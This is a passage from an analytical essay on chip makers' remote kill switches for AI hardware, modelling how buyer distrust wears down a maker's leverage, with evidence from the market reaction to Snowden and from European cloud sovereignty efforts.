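Here s is the share that the source controlled, and σ measures how easily buyers can substitute one supplier for another. The paper sets σ at 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services. If σ is 3 for AI chips, which is only a guess, a shutdown multiplies the region's cost by about 3.2 at the start, 2.2 after one year and 1.3 after five, with half of the fall coming in the first year. A small alternative supplier can therefore reduce a maker's leverage a great deal. Clayton and colleagues similarly argue that in finance, the American-led group of countries would lose an enormous amount of power if its share fell from 90% to 80%.

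The formula probably overstates how much a small rival helps in the first months, because it assumes that the remaining suppliers can produce more when the price rises. A chip factory takes years to build, so a region that lost 80% of its AI chips overnight could not buy replacements from a rival whose output was already sold.

A fall of ten points a year is also very fast for chips in use, since owners rarely throw away working hardware. Suppose instead that the maker's share of new sales falls steadily from 80% in the first year to 40% in the fifth, that the region buys the same number of chips every year, and that each chip lasts five years. At the end of the fifth year, the switch would still stop 60% of the chips in use. If purchases doubled every year, newer chips would make up more of the total, and the figure would be about 48%.

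A maker might not notice this loss of leverage from its sales figures. If the region started with 100,000 chips and that number grew by half each year, it would have about 759,000 after five years. The maker's 40% would be about 304,000 chips, more than three times the 90,000 it started with.

The average could mislead a government trying to stop a dangerous AI project. The buyers with the most reason to fear the switch are likely to leave first, so the remaining 40% might belong mostly to companies that nobody would need to stop.

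The speed of the shift is the most uncertain part of the example, so the table covers different speeds, again with σ at 3. All the rates are illustrative.

| Assumption | Points lost a year | Chips stopped after five years | Cost multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 40% | 1.3 |
| No substitute exists | 0 | 90% | More than 3.2 |
| The buyer is an ally | 2 | 80% | 2.2 |
| The power stays secret | 0 | 90% | 3.2 |
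| The maker has used it once | 15 | 15% | 1.1 |

Buyers who fear a remote shutdown still have to stay with the maker if there is no substitute. They can stockpile parts or fund research into an alternative, so the maker's market share might hold for years and then fall quickly once a rival product works.

An ally would probably move more slowly, since it has less reason to expect a shutdown and often wants the seller's protection. Denmark, for example, ordered more F-35s despite its dispute with Washington over Greenland. But even at two points a year, the cost multiple would fall from 3.2 to 2.2 over five years.

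A secret disabling switch doesn't alarm buyers, but the maker can't use it to make threats, because a threat works only if the target knows about the switch. Its main use is to disable the hardware once, by surprise. If investigators had a 20% chance of finding the switch each year, it would have only a one-in-three chance of staying secret for five years (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Buyers who then learned of it would have reason to distrust the maker's other products as well.

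Using the kill switch once proves that it exists and that someone is willing to use it. In a 2026 survey of 1,500 British, French and German businesses, 67.8% said they would move to a European provider if the United States cut off its technology services, according to TechRadar's *75% of European businesses fear a US tech kill switch*. However, Proton, which ran the survey, sells such alternatives, and respondents do not always do what they say they will. The reaction would also depend on the target, since customers might accept a shutdown of stolen chips much more readily than one that helped Washington win a trade dispute.

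### What happened after the Snowden disclosures

The best-studied loss of trust in American technology began in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed PRISM, a programme through which the agency collected data from large American internet companies. Analysts soon predicted heavy losses for American cloud providers, which rent out computing and storage over the internet.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, estimated a loss of $21.5 billion to $35 billion by 2016. According to Out-Law News, the low figure assumed that American companies would eventually lose 10% of the foreign market, and the high figure assumed 20%. Business Insider's *New Report Shows Edward Snowden Is Seriously Damaging U.S. Tech Firms* gives forecasts as high as $180 billion over three years.

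The research firm Forrester later estimated, in *PRISM's Business Impact*, that American cloud and outsourcing companies missed out on $47 billion of revenue over three years, about a quarter of the highest forecast.

The Register's *Snowden didn't scare many out of US clouds says Forrester* (2015) describes a survey from the summer of 2014, in which Forrester asked 1,668 business and technology managers outside the United States whether security concerns had led their companies to stop or reduce spending on American internet services. Twenty-six percent said yes, and 34% of those gave fear of American spying as a reason, so only about 9% of all the companies had both cut spending and blamed spying. Others cut spending because they wanted to support companies in their own countries or had to obey rules against storing data abroad, according to Nextgov's *Foreign Tech Firms Seemingly Unfazed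 By NSA Surveillance Revelations* (2015).

Surveys of attitudes found a much stronger reaction. In one by NTT Communications, a Japanese company that sells cloud services, 88% of more than 1,000 technology managers said they had changed how they bought such services, according to TechRadar's *Four-fifths of businesses wary of the cloud in post-Snowden world*. They could have done so without changing supplier, for example by asking for encryption or a local data centre.

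Many American providers kept their customers by offering local storage and new encryption. FedScoop's *Is the post-Snowden cloud apocalypse real?* found no mass departure of customers in late 2014. Amazon had just opened a data centre in Frankfurt, although anger at the NSA was especially strong in Germany. Robert Neivert, an executive at the privacy company Private.me, told FedScoop that much of the damage was "hidden in the cost line, not the revenue line", because American companies had to pay for the added storage and encryption.

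Hardware makers may have suffered more. Business Insider reported that Cisco expected to lose about 10% of a quarter's revenue, and that IBM, Microsoft and others had seen sales fall in China. But China was also promoting its own technology companies. ITIF's *Beyond the USA Freedom Act* (2015) argued that the losses would far exceed $35 billion, and that foreign governments had used anger over surveillance as a cover for protectionism. If governments did this, distrust did not cause all of the losses.

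The response to Snowden's disclosures is an imperfect guide to how buyers would react to a kill switch. The disclosures concerned spying that had already happened, which should have provoked a stronger reaction than a possible shutdown would. On the other hand, a kill switch may worry buyers more because encryption can protect data from spies but cannot keep a disabled chip running.

The bans on Huawei's 5G equipment are even weaker evidence about buyers' trust. Governments in Britain and elsewhere ordered phone companies to remove the equipment, so Huawei would have lost sales even if the phone companies had trusted it completely.

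### Separating distrust from other causes

Buyers leave a supplier for many reasons, such as export controls, subsidies that make a domestic product cheaper, or a rival's lower price. Beijing had several motives for limiting Nvidia's chips, so we can't tell from China's falling purchases how much business a maker loses when buyers fear a remote off switch. The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026) reports that people in Europe have worried about outages at cloud companies as well as American politics.

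National policy is especially hard to separate from distrust because distrust can lead to policy. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that would set standards for sensitive government work. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) says no American provider could legally meet them. If the proposal becomes law, some agencies will leave American providers they were happy with. Counting those departures as distrust would overstate the agencies' own fear, but leaving them out would miss the effect of the fears that led politicians to propose the law.

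Researchers could use triple differencing to isolate the effect of a remote disabling switch. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) applies it to American technology restrictions on China, comparing patent applications before and after the restrictions, in affected and unaffected fields, and from different places.

Suppose a maker sells two similar chips and adds a remote-disable switch to one of them. Orders for that chip then fall by 12% among foreign buyers and by 4% among domestic buyers, who have less to fear. Orders for the other chip fall by 5% among foreign buyers and 3% among domestic buyers. The foreign decline exceeds the domestic one by 8 points for the first chip and 2 points for the second, so the switch explains about 6 points of the 12% foreign decline. Price changes and export controls that affect both chips equally cancel out in this comparison.

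The comparison is biased if the switch also changes sales of the second chip. Foreign buyers might move to that chip, which would make the effect look too large, or they might distrust everything the maker sells, which would make the effect look too small. The patent study suggests that American restrictions had a similar spillover, reducing Chinese companies' patent applications in other foreign markets too.

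The necessary data would include monthly orders by customer and chip model, prices, export licence decisions and the scores that buyers gave to losing bids. Researchers could also ask purchasing managers to choose between hypothetical chips that differ in price, speed and whether someone else can disable them. The discount that managers demanded for a chip that someone else can disable would directly measure their fear, though only in hypothetical purchases.

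Nvidia's location requirement applies to foreign neoclouds, so comparing their orders with those of American neoclouds may be a useful test. But the comparison would show the effect of tracking rather than of a remote off switch, and it could be skewed by new American rules on remote access, which affect some of the same foreign companies.

### Why dependence can outlast distrust

Farrell and Newman give a good reason to doubt that frightened buyers will leave. They argue that hubs reinforce themselves in the short to medium term, though they may change eventually. A rival must offer a better service and persuade many users to move together, because each loses by moving alone. AI developers have a similar problem with Nvidia, since much of their software and experience is built around its chips.

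European cloud providers lost share of their home market years after Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) reports that their share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and then stayed there. Their revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 70% of the European market.

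Distrust has grown since President Trump returned to office. In OpenCloud's *Bitkom Cloud Report 2026*, 85% of German companies surveyed say their country depends too much on American cloud providers. T-Systems, part of Deutsche Telekom, says demand for its European-controlled cloud services has more than quadrupled since mid-2025, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026). The three American companies still have more than 70% of the market.

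The new European contracts are small by comparison. Le Monde Informatique reports that the European Commission awarded four in April 2026, worth up to €180 million over six years. That is up to €30 million a year, or about 0.05% of a market worth €61 billion in 2024. The Catalan government's contract is larger, at about €400 million, according to Telecompaper's *T-Systems lands EUR 400 mln Catalan govt cloud contract*. Even if Catalonia spent it all in one year, it would be less than 1% of the market.

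This evidence suggests that fear alone would shift far less than ten points of market share a year where the feared product is clearly better. A maker could probably keep most of its foreign customers for several years after they began to worry about a kill switch. Its leverage may still weaken during that time, even if its market share holds steady. European governments seem to be moving their most sensitive work to local machines first, and a country that can run its hospitals and ministries on those machines has less to fear from a shutdown, even if most of its companies still use American ones.

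Lock-in can also work against the original maker once a customer has left. Neivert told FedScoop in 2014 that European buyers might take months or years to approve a new cloud supplier, but that once they had chosen one, "it's done for 10 years".
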